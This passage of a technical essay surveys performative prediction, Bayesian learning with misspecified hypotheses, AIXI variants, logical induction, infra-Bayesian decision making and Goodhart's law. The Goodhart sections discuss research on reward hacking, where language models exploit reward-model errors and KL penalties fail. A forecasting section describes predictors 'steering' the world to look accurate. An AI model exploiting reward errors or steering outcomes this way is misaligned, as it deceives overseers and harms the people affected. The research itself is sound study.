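Even a forecaster who cannot control how the world responds can randomize the forecast. Suppose the service announces 49.99 per cent on about half of all days and 50 per cent on the rest. The bridge jams whenever the forecast is 49.99 per cent and never when it is 50, so it jams on about half of all days, as forecast. This is a weak kind of correctness, because anyone who separated the two forecasts would find that 49.99 per cent always meant a jam. Similarly, the mapmaker would gain nothing by tossing a coin to decide which map to publish, because the builders would still see the map and defy it.

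Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always meet this weaker standard efficiently, however abruptly outcomes depend on the forecast. He assumes that outcomes stay within a fixed range and that a forecast about someone may change their outcome but not the facts it was based on. For example, a forecast of heart disease may change a patient's treatment, but not her age or smoking history. The forecaster chooses in advance a set of tests, each of which checks whether forecasts and outcomes agree on average for some kind of case or some level of forecast. After n forecasts, the error on these tests is on the order of 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many forecasts.

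An algorithm called K29 achieves this. Before each forecast, it adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to those from cases and forecasts similar to the current case and the forecast it is considering. It then looks for a forecast that makes this sum zero. If the sum is positive or zero at 100 per cent, it announces 100 per cent, and if the sum is negative or zero at 0 per cent, it announces 0 per cent. Otherwise the sum is positive at 0 per cent and negative at 100 per cent, so it must be zero somewhere in between, provided that the weights vary continuously with the forecast. After many rounds, the forecaster keeps all the prediction rules the algorithm has used and picks one at random for each new case.

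This argument depends on continuity, as the arguments did in 1954, but the forecaster now supplies it. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had to assume that the world responds continuously to forecasts, while K29 requires only a continuous measure of similarity between forecasts. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover tests that distinguish sharply between forecasts of 49.99 and 50 per cent.

### Retraining a model on the data it creates

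Machine-learning systems usually make many individual predictions at once, and their operators retrain them as new data arrive. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the fixed-point idea to this setting. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. If a bank predicts that an applicant may default, for instance, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

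Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. A loss function measures how wrong a model is on a given case, and Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from D. Perdomo and colleagues define two standards for a model θ*:

- It is performatively stable if Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every θ. No other model would do better on the data that θ* produces.
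- It is performatively optimal if Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ. No other model would do better on the data that it would itself produce.

Retraining only tests whether a model is stable. The operator uses a model, collects the resulting data, finds the model that best fits the data and repeats the process. If the current model is stable, retraining gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. Changing the model by some distance shifts the distribution of data by at most ε times that distance. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so a large γ means that the loss rises quickly as the model moves away from the best one. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model change. Each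 round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

The bridge forecast is a simple case in which the forecast itself is the model. If the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. For the milder drivers ε is 0.6, so each error was 60 per cent of the one before. For the more reactive drivers ε is 1.2, and the corrections diverge.

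All the assumptions matter. In one of the counterexamples, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is always εθ, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times the model's value. This loss has no curvature, so retraining moves any positive θ to −1 and any negative θ to 1. The stable model is θ = 0, but retraining from any other starting point alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

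Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation based on a real credit-scoring dataset. Simulated loan applicants altered some of their features, such as the number of open credit lines, to improve their scores, and the lender retrained its model on the altered data. The model settled within a few rounds of retraining when features were hard to alter and applicants changed them little, but it diverged when applicants could change them a lot. The applicants' responses were simulated, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how strongly real applicants respond.

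Later work has loosened these conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives what it calls an unconditional reduction from regret minimization to performative stability. An algorithm's regret is how much worse it has done than the best single model would have done on the same data. The result therefore links stability to low regret, which many standard learning algorithms already achieve. The jump at one half shows that a single stable model may not exist, so an unconditional guarantee must allow something looser, such as a random choice among several models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that even under the original conditions, plain retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, so operators stop once the changes become small enough.

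The feedback can also pass through text. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates its results on retraining language models to this work on stability. It also cites findings that repeated training on generated text can make a model lose some of the variety in its original data, a problem called model collapse.

### Why a stable prediction can be a bad one

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never give a reason to change it. The data don't show what would have happened under a different model, which might have made fewer errors or led to a better result for the people affected.

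In the bridge example, very little accuracy is lost. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is about 54.5 per cent, slightly below the stable 56.25. The bridge then jams on about 57.3 per cent of days, so the forecast is a little wrong, but jams are a little more regular and so easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are always close together when the data respond weakly to the model, the loss curves sharply enough, and small changes in the data have a limited effect on the loss.

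Perdomo found a case in which forecasts can pass tests of accuracy and still have a high average error. Suppose an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who mixes forecasts of one half and very slightly more can pass every continuous test of accuracy, as closely as anyone likes. But these forecasts make the event happen about half the time, so it is as hard to predict as a coin toss, and the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast could produce. If the forecaster announced 0 instead, the event would happen only 1 per cent of the time and the average squared error would be 0.01.

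A predictor can thus reduce its error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning is fitting the world as it is, and steering is pushing the world towards a state that is easier to predict. An agent that optimizes the accuracy of its predictions has a reason to do both, even if nobody intended it to change the world.

Several predictions can also be stable, each leading to a different outcome. Suppose customers run on a bank with probability f(p) = 3p² − 2p³ when a trusted analyst puts the chance of a run at p. This function is continuous and has three fixed points, at 0, one half and 1. If the analyst announces 0, nobody runs, and if she announces 1, everybody does. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that doesn't ruin the bank.

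The choice has to be based on a goal other than accuracy. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) says that accuracy "can be a paradoxical notion" when predictions determine interventions, and that a loss function can reward favourable outcomes as well as correct forecasts. A traffic service that cared only about keeping the bridge clear would predict a jam with certainty every morning, since that brings the jam rate down to 30 per cent. It would be wrong on seven days in ten, and drivers who noticed would stop listening, so f would no longer describe how they respond.

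## What can an agent learn when all its hypotheses are false?

An agent that is smaller than its world, and whose forecasts change the things they describe, will often have no true hypothesis among those it considers. The commuter with two false hypotheses about the bridge became nearly certain of one of them. Bayes' rule still gave her a guarantee that holds however the bridge behaves.

### A guarantee that needs no true hypothesis

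The guarantee concerns log loss, a way of scoring probability forecasts. If a forecaster gave probability p to what then happened, her loss is log(1/p). With logarithms to base 2, loss is measured in bits, so she loses one bit if she gave the event a 50 per cent chance and two bits if she gave it 25 per cent. The probabilities of successive events multiply, so their losses add up. Her total loss on a sequence of observations x is log(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the probability she gave to the whole sequence.

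A Bayesian agent's P(x) is a weighted average over its hypotheses. Let w(h) be the prior of hypothesis h, and P_h(x) the probability of x if h is true. Then, for every h in the class,

P(x) = Σ w(h′) P_h′(x) ≥ w(h) P_h(x),

because the sum on the left includes the term on the right and no term is negative. Taking the logarithm of one over each side reverses the inequality:

log(1/P(x)) ≤ log(1/P_h(x)) + log(1/w(h)).

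The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most log(1/w(h)). The commuter gave each of her two hypotheses a prior of one half, so her total loss can never exceed the better one's by more than one bit, however many years she drives to work. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the limit would be about 20 bits. The bound holds even if x didn't come from one of the hypotheses, or from any probability distribution.

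In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts according to their track records. AIXI's experts include every computable predictor, so AIXI will predict nearly as well as any of them even in a world that no program could generate. Demski and Garrabrant therefore prefer not to say that AIXI assumes the world is computable.

However, the guarantee is only relative to the commuter's own hypotheses. If the bridge jams on three days in ten, someone who always forecasts 30 per cent loses about 0.88 bits a day on average. The 50 per cent hypothesis loses 1 bit and the 10 per cent hypothesis about 1.10. The commuter ends up losing about 1 bit a day, as the bound allows.

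It also covers only predictions, and good predictions don't ensure good actions. Suppose the commuter wrongly believes that a nearby tunnel is always blocked. She will keep using the bridge, and however well she forecasts its traffic, she will never see evidence against her belief about the tunnel.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability. One assumes that the environment is drawn from AIXI's own prior, which makes AIXI optimal almost by definition. Another concerns a modified agent that uses Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acting as if it were true. This agent eventually does as well as possible, but the proof also requires the environment to be in its hypothesis class.

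### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 1/4 or 3/4, and gives each a prior of 1/2. The coin is fair.

A head is three times as likely under the 3/4 hypothesis as under the 1/4 hypothesis, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three. Each tail multiplies them by one third. After d more heads than tails, the odds are 3^d to 1:

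| Heads minus tails | Probability of the 3/4 hypothesis | Forecast of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2% | 25.6% |
| −2 | 10% | 30% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 70% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 74.4% |

Because the coin is fair, the number of heads minus the number of tails is equally likely to rise or fall by one at each toss. This difference keeps returning to zero, but it also reaches ever larger values in both directions. After 100 tosses, there is about a three in four chance that the counts differ by at least four, in which case the agent is almost 99 per cent sure of a false hypothesis. With probability one, it will later become just as sure of the other hypothesis, and will keep switching between the two forever.

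The agent's first forecast, 50 per cent, was correct, but the agent abandoned it as it updated on the evidence. The agent's prior rules out the endless reversals, because if either hypothesis were true, one side of the coin would pull steadily ahead and the agent's beliefs would settle.

The log-loss bound holds throughout. Each hypothesis loses about 1.21 bits per toss on average, as does the agent in the long run. A forecaster who always predicted 50 per cent would lose 1 bit per toss.

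Endless reversals require two hypotheses to be exactly equally wrong, which will rarely happen. If the coin landed heads 51 per cent of the time, the agent would eventually settle on the 3/4 hypothesis. But that could take thousands of tosses, and the agent would then forecast 75 per cent forever. Adding a fair-coin hypothesis would solve the original problem even if its prior were one in a million, since the agent could then lose at most 20 bits more than a forecaster who always said 50 per cent. An embedded agent may be unable to do this, because the true hypothesis may be too big to add.

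Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can fail without realizability:

- Calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events forecast at 75 per cent happen 75 per cent of the time. When the coin agent forecasts about 75 per cent, heads come up half the time.
- Estimates of averages. An insurer's model may fit ordinary years well but wrongly include a one-in-a-million chance of a gigantic claim. This hardly affects its log loss, yet its estimate of the average claim can be wrong by any amount.
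- Latent variables, which a model infers without observing them. A model of exam results that leaves out private coaching may predict next year's marks well and still misjudge the pupils' ability.
- Causal structure. A model in which barometers cause storms can forecast storms well, but it gives bad advice to anyone who wants to prevent one.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI's hypotheses take actions as outside inputs and describe how an environment responds to them. In their work on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct way to include the agent in its own model. Their variant, joint AIXI, treats its actions and percepts as a single sequence, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. It predicts this sequence with a weighted mixture of, roughly speaking, all the processes that a program could simulate.

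The agent's own actions then become evidence about the world. Each action raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it, just as a percept does. Wyeth and Hutter compare this to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for, including things it doesn't cause. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats the same feature as an advantage, because an agent's choice can be good evidence of what similar agents will choose.

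Realizability fails for joint AIXI because its actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about the action sequence, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

They analysed joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where every action is 0 or 1 and every percept copies the action just taken. Adapting a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, they proved that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls towards zero. The original AIXI has the copying environment in its hypothesis class, so the probability it gives to the same percepts stays above some positive number. AIXI's total log loss on the percepts therefore stays below a fixed limit, while joint AIXI's grows without limit.

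A person would spot the pattern within a few rounds. The log-loss bound still applies to joint AIXI, but only to actions and percepts taken together. One hypothesis is that the actions are coin tosses and the percepts copy them. It predicts every percept perfectly but incurs one bit of log loss on every action, so joint AIXI can stay within the bound and still predict percepts badly.

A small change to the mixture, called normalization, prevents this failure. Some programs stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. Normalization divides each probability by their sum, so 0.3 for a 1 and 0.1 for a 0 become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with normalization, the probability given to the correct next percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment in the class, even if an adversary chooses the actions. They doubt that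 this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

Researchers had generally presumed that joint AIXI would fail, so they developed other versions of AIXI. The new proof only partly supports that presumption, because the harmful action sequence must be uncomputable and a working agent would choose its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that joint AIXI may never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

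### Knowing the laws without knowing what follows

Bayes' rule also assumes that the agent knows what each hypothesis predicts. If an agent has the right laws but no time to work out what they imply, it cannot tell how much an observation supports them.

Uncertainty about what follows from one's beliefs is called logical uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate it with a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. An agent would need an observation to determine the output if it depended on a coin toss that nobody saw, but could work it out by reasoning alone if it depended on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even.

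Standard probability theory cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

If an agent starts with imperfect probabilities for mathematical statements and updates them by Bayes' rule whenever it proves a theorem, its beliefs swing wildly, much as they did with the coin. Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* that the cause is the lack of a fully correct hypothesis in any computable prior over mathematics. By a consequence of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution is consistent with everything that a sufficiently rich mathematical theory implies.

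### Beliefs as market prices

A traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But to avoid every Dutch book, an agent would have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit the agent.

"Logical Induction" treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and each day the agent must be willing to buy or sell any share at its current price. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs more and more theorems. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling whose trades for day n can be computed in time that grows as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

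Garrabrant and colleagues test whether a trader exploits the market by valuing its holdings in every way that the theorems published so far allow. The trader exploits the market if these values have a fixed lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no such trader exploits is a logical inductor, and they gave an algorithm that produces one.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. She risks 50 cents a day until the theorem is published, so her total risk is finite. After that, she gains 50 cents a day at no risk, so she exploits the market. A logical inductor must therefore raise the price.

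The same reasoning prevents endless swings. If the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents each time. So a logical inductor's probability for each statement has to settle down. (The full proof takes more care, because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price.)

A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer to run as its input grows. For large enough n, the inductor will be confident by day n that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take centuries. Otherwise, a trader who had noticed the pattern could profit. Similarly, if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the inductor will give each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent.

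The requirement that orders vary continuously also deals with self-reference. For example, a statement might be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, no price would balance their orders, just as no forecast was correct when drivers responded with a jump. If their orders instead change continuously from buying to selling as the price rises, there is a price at which they do neither.

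These results concern belief, but an agent needs more than beliefs to act. The algorithm cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. For example, someone who wanted to know about Goldbach's conjecture could not direct the algorithm to work on related statements.

To choose, an agent must also consider what would happen if it took actions it will not take. If the agent is a deterministic program, "this program takes the other action" is a false mathematical statement. A logical inductor's probability for a statement that deduction refutes tends to zero, and its beliefs about what would follow from such a statement are not guaranteed to be sensible.

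The algorithm is also extremely slow, and no program can compute in general how long the algorithm's beliefs will take to become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues intend it as a theoretical ideal, not for practical use.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A logical inductor doesn't need a complete list of consequences, and an agent might not need a complete description of the world if its hypotheses covered only the parts it understood. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, is based on this idea. Each hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges an action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

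For the fair coin, a vague but true hypothesis of this kind might be that the chance of heads lies between 1/4 and 3/4 and may change from toss to toss. Suppose a dealer sells tickets that pay $1 if the next toss is heads, so each is worth 50 cents on average. The Bayesian agent with two false hypotheses will pay 70 cents for a ticket whenever heads are four ahead. The infra-Bayesian agent will never pay more than 25 cents, the ticket's value in the worst case. It can't lose money on average, but it will also turn down a profitable ticket at 40 cents.

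Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give a formal version for repeated decisions. A hypothesis M assigns to each action a a convex set M(a) of distributions over outcomes, where convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. In each round, the environment may produce any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The guaranteed value of an action is

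f(a) = the minimum, over all μ in M(a), of the expected reward under μ.

The agent cannot simply choose the action with the highest f(a), because it doesn't know which of its hypotheses is true and has to learn this from experience. Realizability now requires much less, since the environment only has to stay within the limits set by one of the hypotheses.

Appel and Kosoy measure the agent's success by regret. If M is true, the agent's regret over T rounds is T times the highest guaranteed value, minus its expected total reward in the worst environment that M allows. They proved that regret grows no faster than about √T in two important settings. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so it falls about tenfold when there are a hundred times as many rounds. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had given a bound of the same form for a simpler setting, in which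 current choices don't affect later options.

This standard is fairly lenient because it compares the agent with what it could have been sure of getting. Many researchers compare an agent with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid that comparison because, in some environments of this kind, every agent's regret under it would grow exponentially with the length of a task. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and in at least one of their settings it is not known whether an efficient algorithm can match its regret.

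### Is worst-case reasoning too cautious?

If a hypothesis allows almost anything, every action looks terrible in the worst case and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Even with a tighter hypothesis, the agent may pass up good opportunities, like the ticket at 40 cents.

Appel and Kosoy give a partial answer. Several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and an agent with low regret under all of them will do about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. For example, if a slot machine pays out 65 per cent of the time, then the hypotheses that it pays out at least 30 per cent of the time and at least 60 per cent of the time are both true. An agent that considers both will learn to win about 60 per cent of the time or more. The agent becomes less cautious as it learns, provided that one of its favourable hypotheses is true.

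In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first working infra-Bayesian agent of this kind. In one test it chose between two slot machines. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every step. The agent always chose the second machine, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4, and it would have kept doing so however long the first had paid more. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice because an adversary could make the first machine look attractive and then lower its payouts. They also concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted values would have chosen the second machine too.

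A second test measured the cost of caution. One machine paid out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent didn't know which was which. In safe worlds that was all. In risky worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of costing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probability to the world being risky and prepared for the worse case. The Bayesian agents in the table started with a definite probability and always chose the machine with the higher expected reward. Regret here means the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true world:

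| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent had the same median regret as the table's Bayesian with the right prior in mostly risky worlds, and about a hundred times as much in mostly safe ones. A Bayesian with the right prior that used Thompson sampling did worse in the risky worlds, with a median regret of 28.8. The infra-Bayesian agent's large advantage was over Bayesians with a badly wrong prior. Someone who trusts her prior would therefore lose about 39 points for no benefit by using the infra-Bayesian agent, while someone who doesn't might gladly accept that loss to avoid losing 600.

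Even the Bayesian agent that did so badly had the true world in its hypothesis class, with a prior of 1 per cent, so the experiment tested a bad prior rather than a missing hypothesis. The log-loss bound implies that this prior could add fewer than seven bits to the agent's total log loss. But log loss measures only how improbable the agent thought an outcome was, regardless of the damage it did, and here one surprise could lose the agent 1,000 points.

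The agent that Aryal and colleagues built also falls far short of Appel and Kosoy's guarantee. Its regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and it handles only small problems in which one round does not affect the next.

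## When does optimizing with an inexact model do harm?

An agent that distrusts its model can act cautiously, but this reduces its reward. Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm an inexact model does. Manheim argues in his 2019 paper that some harm is certain, because nobody can fully represent even a moderately complex system, which makes the single-agent forms of overoptimization "inevitable".

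An inexact model doesn't necessarily make optimizing harmful. A model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose, as the thermostat illustrates and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Even when a model omits something relevant, the result may be only a disappointment, meaning that the agent gets less than the metric indicated. It is a loss if the agent gets less than it would have by optimizing less. Noise in the metric is enough to cause a disappointment, but not a loss.

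### Noisy metrics

Suppose a firm hires whichever applicant gets the highest test score. Each score M is the sum of the applicant's ability G, which is what the firm wants, and luck X:

M = G + X

Ability and luck are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an applicant scored m, then G and X add up to m. Since they follow the same distribution, neither can be expected to contribute more than the other, so each has an expected value of half the score:

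E[G | M = m] = m/2

The firm can choose more carefully by testing more people:

| Applicants | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected ability | Expected ability if the firm could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner's ability is always about half the winning score, but testing more applicants still gets the firm a better employee. More noise slows this improvement without reversing it. If luck has variance v and the winning score is m, the winner's expected ability is m/(1 + v), so with v = 4 it is a fifth of the score.

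By the definition that Manheim and Garrabrant give, the firm therefore never overoptimizes, although its case is the standard example of the regressional form.

A firm that knows the formula can avoid disappointment on average by halving every score, but it will still hire the same person because the ranking doesn't change. The correction can change the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one applicant scores 4 on a test where luck has variance 1, and another scores 3 on a longer test where luck has variance 0.25. Their expected abilities are 2 and 2.4, so the firm should hire the applicant with the lower score.

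### Errors with heavy tails

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often the gap is very large. In a normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare.

Suppose the probability that luck exceeds x is 1/x³, for every x of at least 1. The luckiest of 1,000 applicants typically has luck of around 10, and the luckiest of a million has luck of around 100. The most able of a million applicants has an ability of only about 4.9, so the highest score will almost certainly belong to someone with extreme luck. An applicant who scores 10 has an expected ability of about 0.4, and one who scores 100 has an expected ability of about 0.04. If luck were normally distributed, their expected abilities would be 5 and 50.

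The average applicant has an ability of 0, so a firm that tests a million people does hardly better than one that hires at random. It does worse than a firm that tests ten, because among ten people ability still strongly affects who scores highest. This loss occurs even though the metric's only error is independent noise.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for error that is independent of the goal. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected value of the goal falls back to the average over all options as an agent raises the minimum score it will accept. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, that expected value instead grows without limit.

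OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that checking whether a response is helpful or accurate takes people a lot of time. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict human preferences, then train the language model to get high predicted rewards. To keep the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, they usually add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from that of the original.

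Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if rewards have a heavy tail. Suppose the original model gets a reward above x with probability 1/x³, so that it gets more than 1,000 once in a billion responses. A new model could produce such responses once in a hundred and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by more than 10, while its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.15. If it instead produced rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses, its average reward would rise by at least as much, and the divergence would be about 0.0003. The penalty can therefore be arbitrarily small for the same gain in reward. If the high rewards come from errors, responses are on average no better than before.

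The proof shows that such models exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models and mostly found light ones. For example, the rewards that one model gave to 16,000 responses from a chatbot roughly followed a normal distribution. They then searched directly for text with an extreme reward. If one in every hundred of the chatbot's responses had been the best text they found, its KL divergence would have been over 13 and its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. They searched only a tiny part of the possible texts, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

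A bounded reward would rule out this failure, but it can introduce another error. Profits from trading shares, for example, have heavy tails, and an agent with bounded rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, that optimizing against small reward models eventually made responses worse by the true standard. Light tails don't explain this finding. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in reward models are not independent of the goal, so optimizing for error may favour features that people dislike.

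They give a simple example. Suppose the goal follows a standard normal distribution, and the metric is exactly right except for options whose goal value lies between −1 and 1. Those options have normally distributed errors with variance 4. The errors average zero at every value of the goal and have light tails, but they are large enough to produce nearly all the highest scores. However strictly the agent selects, it ends up with an option from the middle range. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because an option near the top of the range needs a smaller error to reach a given score.)

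The result is worse if only bad options have these errors, for example those with a goal value between −3 and −2. Mild selection mostly picks good options, because bad ones are rare and few of them have a large enough error to be selected. Very strict selection almost always picks an option close to −2, which is far worse than choosing at random. Errors that depend on the goal can therefore make the agent do worse than average, while heavy-tailed independent errors can at worst bring it back to the average.

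### Actions outside the region observed

The firm chose among existing applicants. An agent can also create situations nobody has observed, where its model may fail even if the metric has no random error.

In an extremal failure through model insufficiency, the factor the model omits may have little effect on the available data. Suppose a farmer adds x units of fertilizer, and the true benefit is x − 0.01x². She has tried only up to 10 units, and her model predicts a benefit of x. In that range the omitted term reduces the predicted benefit by at most a tenth, so the model appears accurate. The true benefit peaks at x = 50 and falls to zero at x = 100. At x = 200 her model predicts a benefit of 200, but the true benefit is −200.

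Careful measurement of small doses could have revealed the omitted term, but it would not help with a regime change. For example, a ferry company earns more with every tonne it loads, and its boats have carried up to 400 tonnes. Its loading records fit a boat that capsizes at 500 tonnes just as well as one that capsizes at 5,000. To learn which boat it has, the company would need another kind of information, such as the boat's design.

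A causal failure can occur within the range of the data. In the firm's records, applicants who scored m had an expected ability of m/2. Giving an applicant the answers raises the score by increasing X, but doesn't change ability. The formula still works for scores the firm only observes, but not for scores someone has raised in this way. The intervention can also do direct harm. A manager who notices that the busiest shops have the longest queues might close some tills to lengthen the queues, and lose customers.

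To cover these cases, Manheim adds the premises that an approximation is likely to be less accurate far from the data it came from, and that systems change more the more an agent optimizes them. These premises make a loss likely for an agent that optimizes hard and moves far from what it has observed. An agent that stays close to familiar situations, or whose errors are independent with light tails, may only get less than it expected. A single agent's model is inevitably somewhat inaccurate, but the inaccuracy doesn't always cause a loss.

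### Must a good regulator be a model?

Manheim also infers from the Conant–Ashby theorem that an agent can control a system only imperfectly if the agent's model is simpler than the system.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, studied a regulator that observes the state of a system and chooses a response. The state and the response determine an outcome. They called a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning with the lowest possible entropy, and uses no unnecessary randomness. They proved that a good regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

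*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator produces outcome 1. In the third, it tosses a coin to choose between a response that leads to outcome 1 and one that leads to outcome 3. Outcome 1 then has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to outcome 1, the entropy would be zero. Any regulator that randomizes between different outcomes could reduce the entropy by favouring the one that is already more common.

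A regulator can respond consistently to a system without having a model of it. Suppose someone wants a quiet bedroom, and shutting the window keeps out all noise from the street. A device that always shuts the window is a perfect regulator by Conant and Ashby's standard, yet it contains no information about the state of the street. The implication Manheim draws is therefore false in general. It holds when different states need different responses and the regulator has too few, which is the counting argument again. The standard also doesn't depend on whether the outcome is desirable, so a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would meet it.

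John Wentworth, who in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the original title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper, proved a stronger result under stronger conditions. Imagine a scout who surveys a valley in the evening and learns only the next morning whether his task is to cross the river, hide or build a camp. He has to keep notes overnight, and he wants them as short as possible without harming his decision. Wentworth's conditions are that

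- the regulator makes the best possible decisions;
- information arrives in stages, so that the regulator has to store some of it;
- the regulator stores as little as it can;
- whenever two sets of observations justify different beliefs about the system, at least one possible task calls for different decisions.

Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to the Bayesian probabilities of the system's states, given what the regulator has observed. The scout needs such complete notes because he doesn't know which task he will get. If he knew he would have to cross the river, he could write down only the location of the ford.

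*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original result to regulators that see only part of the system, and stresses that the theorem concerns their behaviour, not their internal structure. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret any agent that keeps a system within acceptable limits as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. These beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation and may be trivial, as they would be for the device that shuts the window.

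### What capable agents must know

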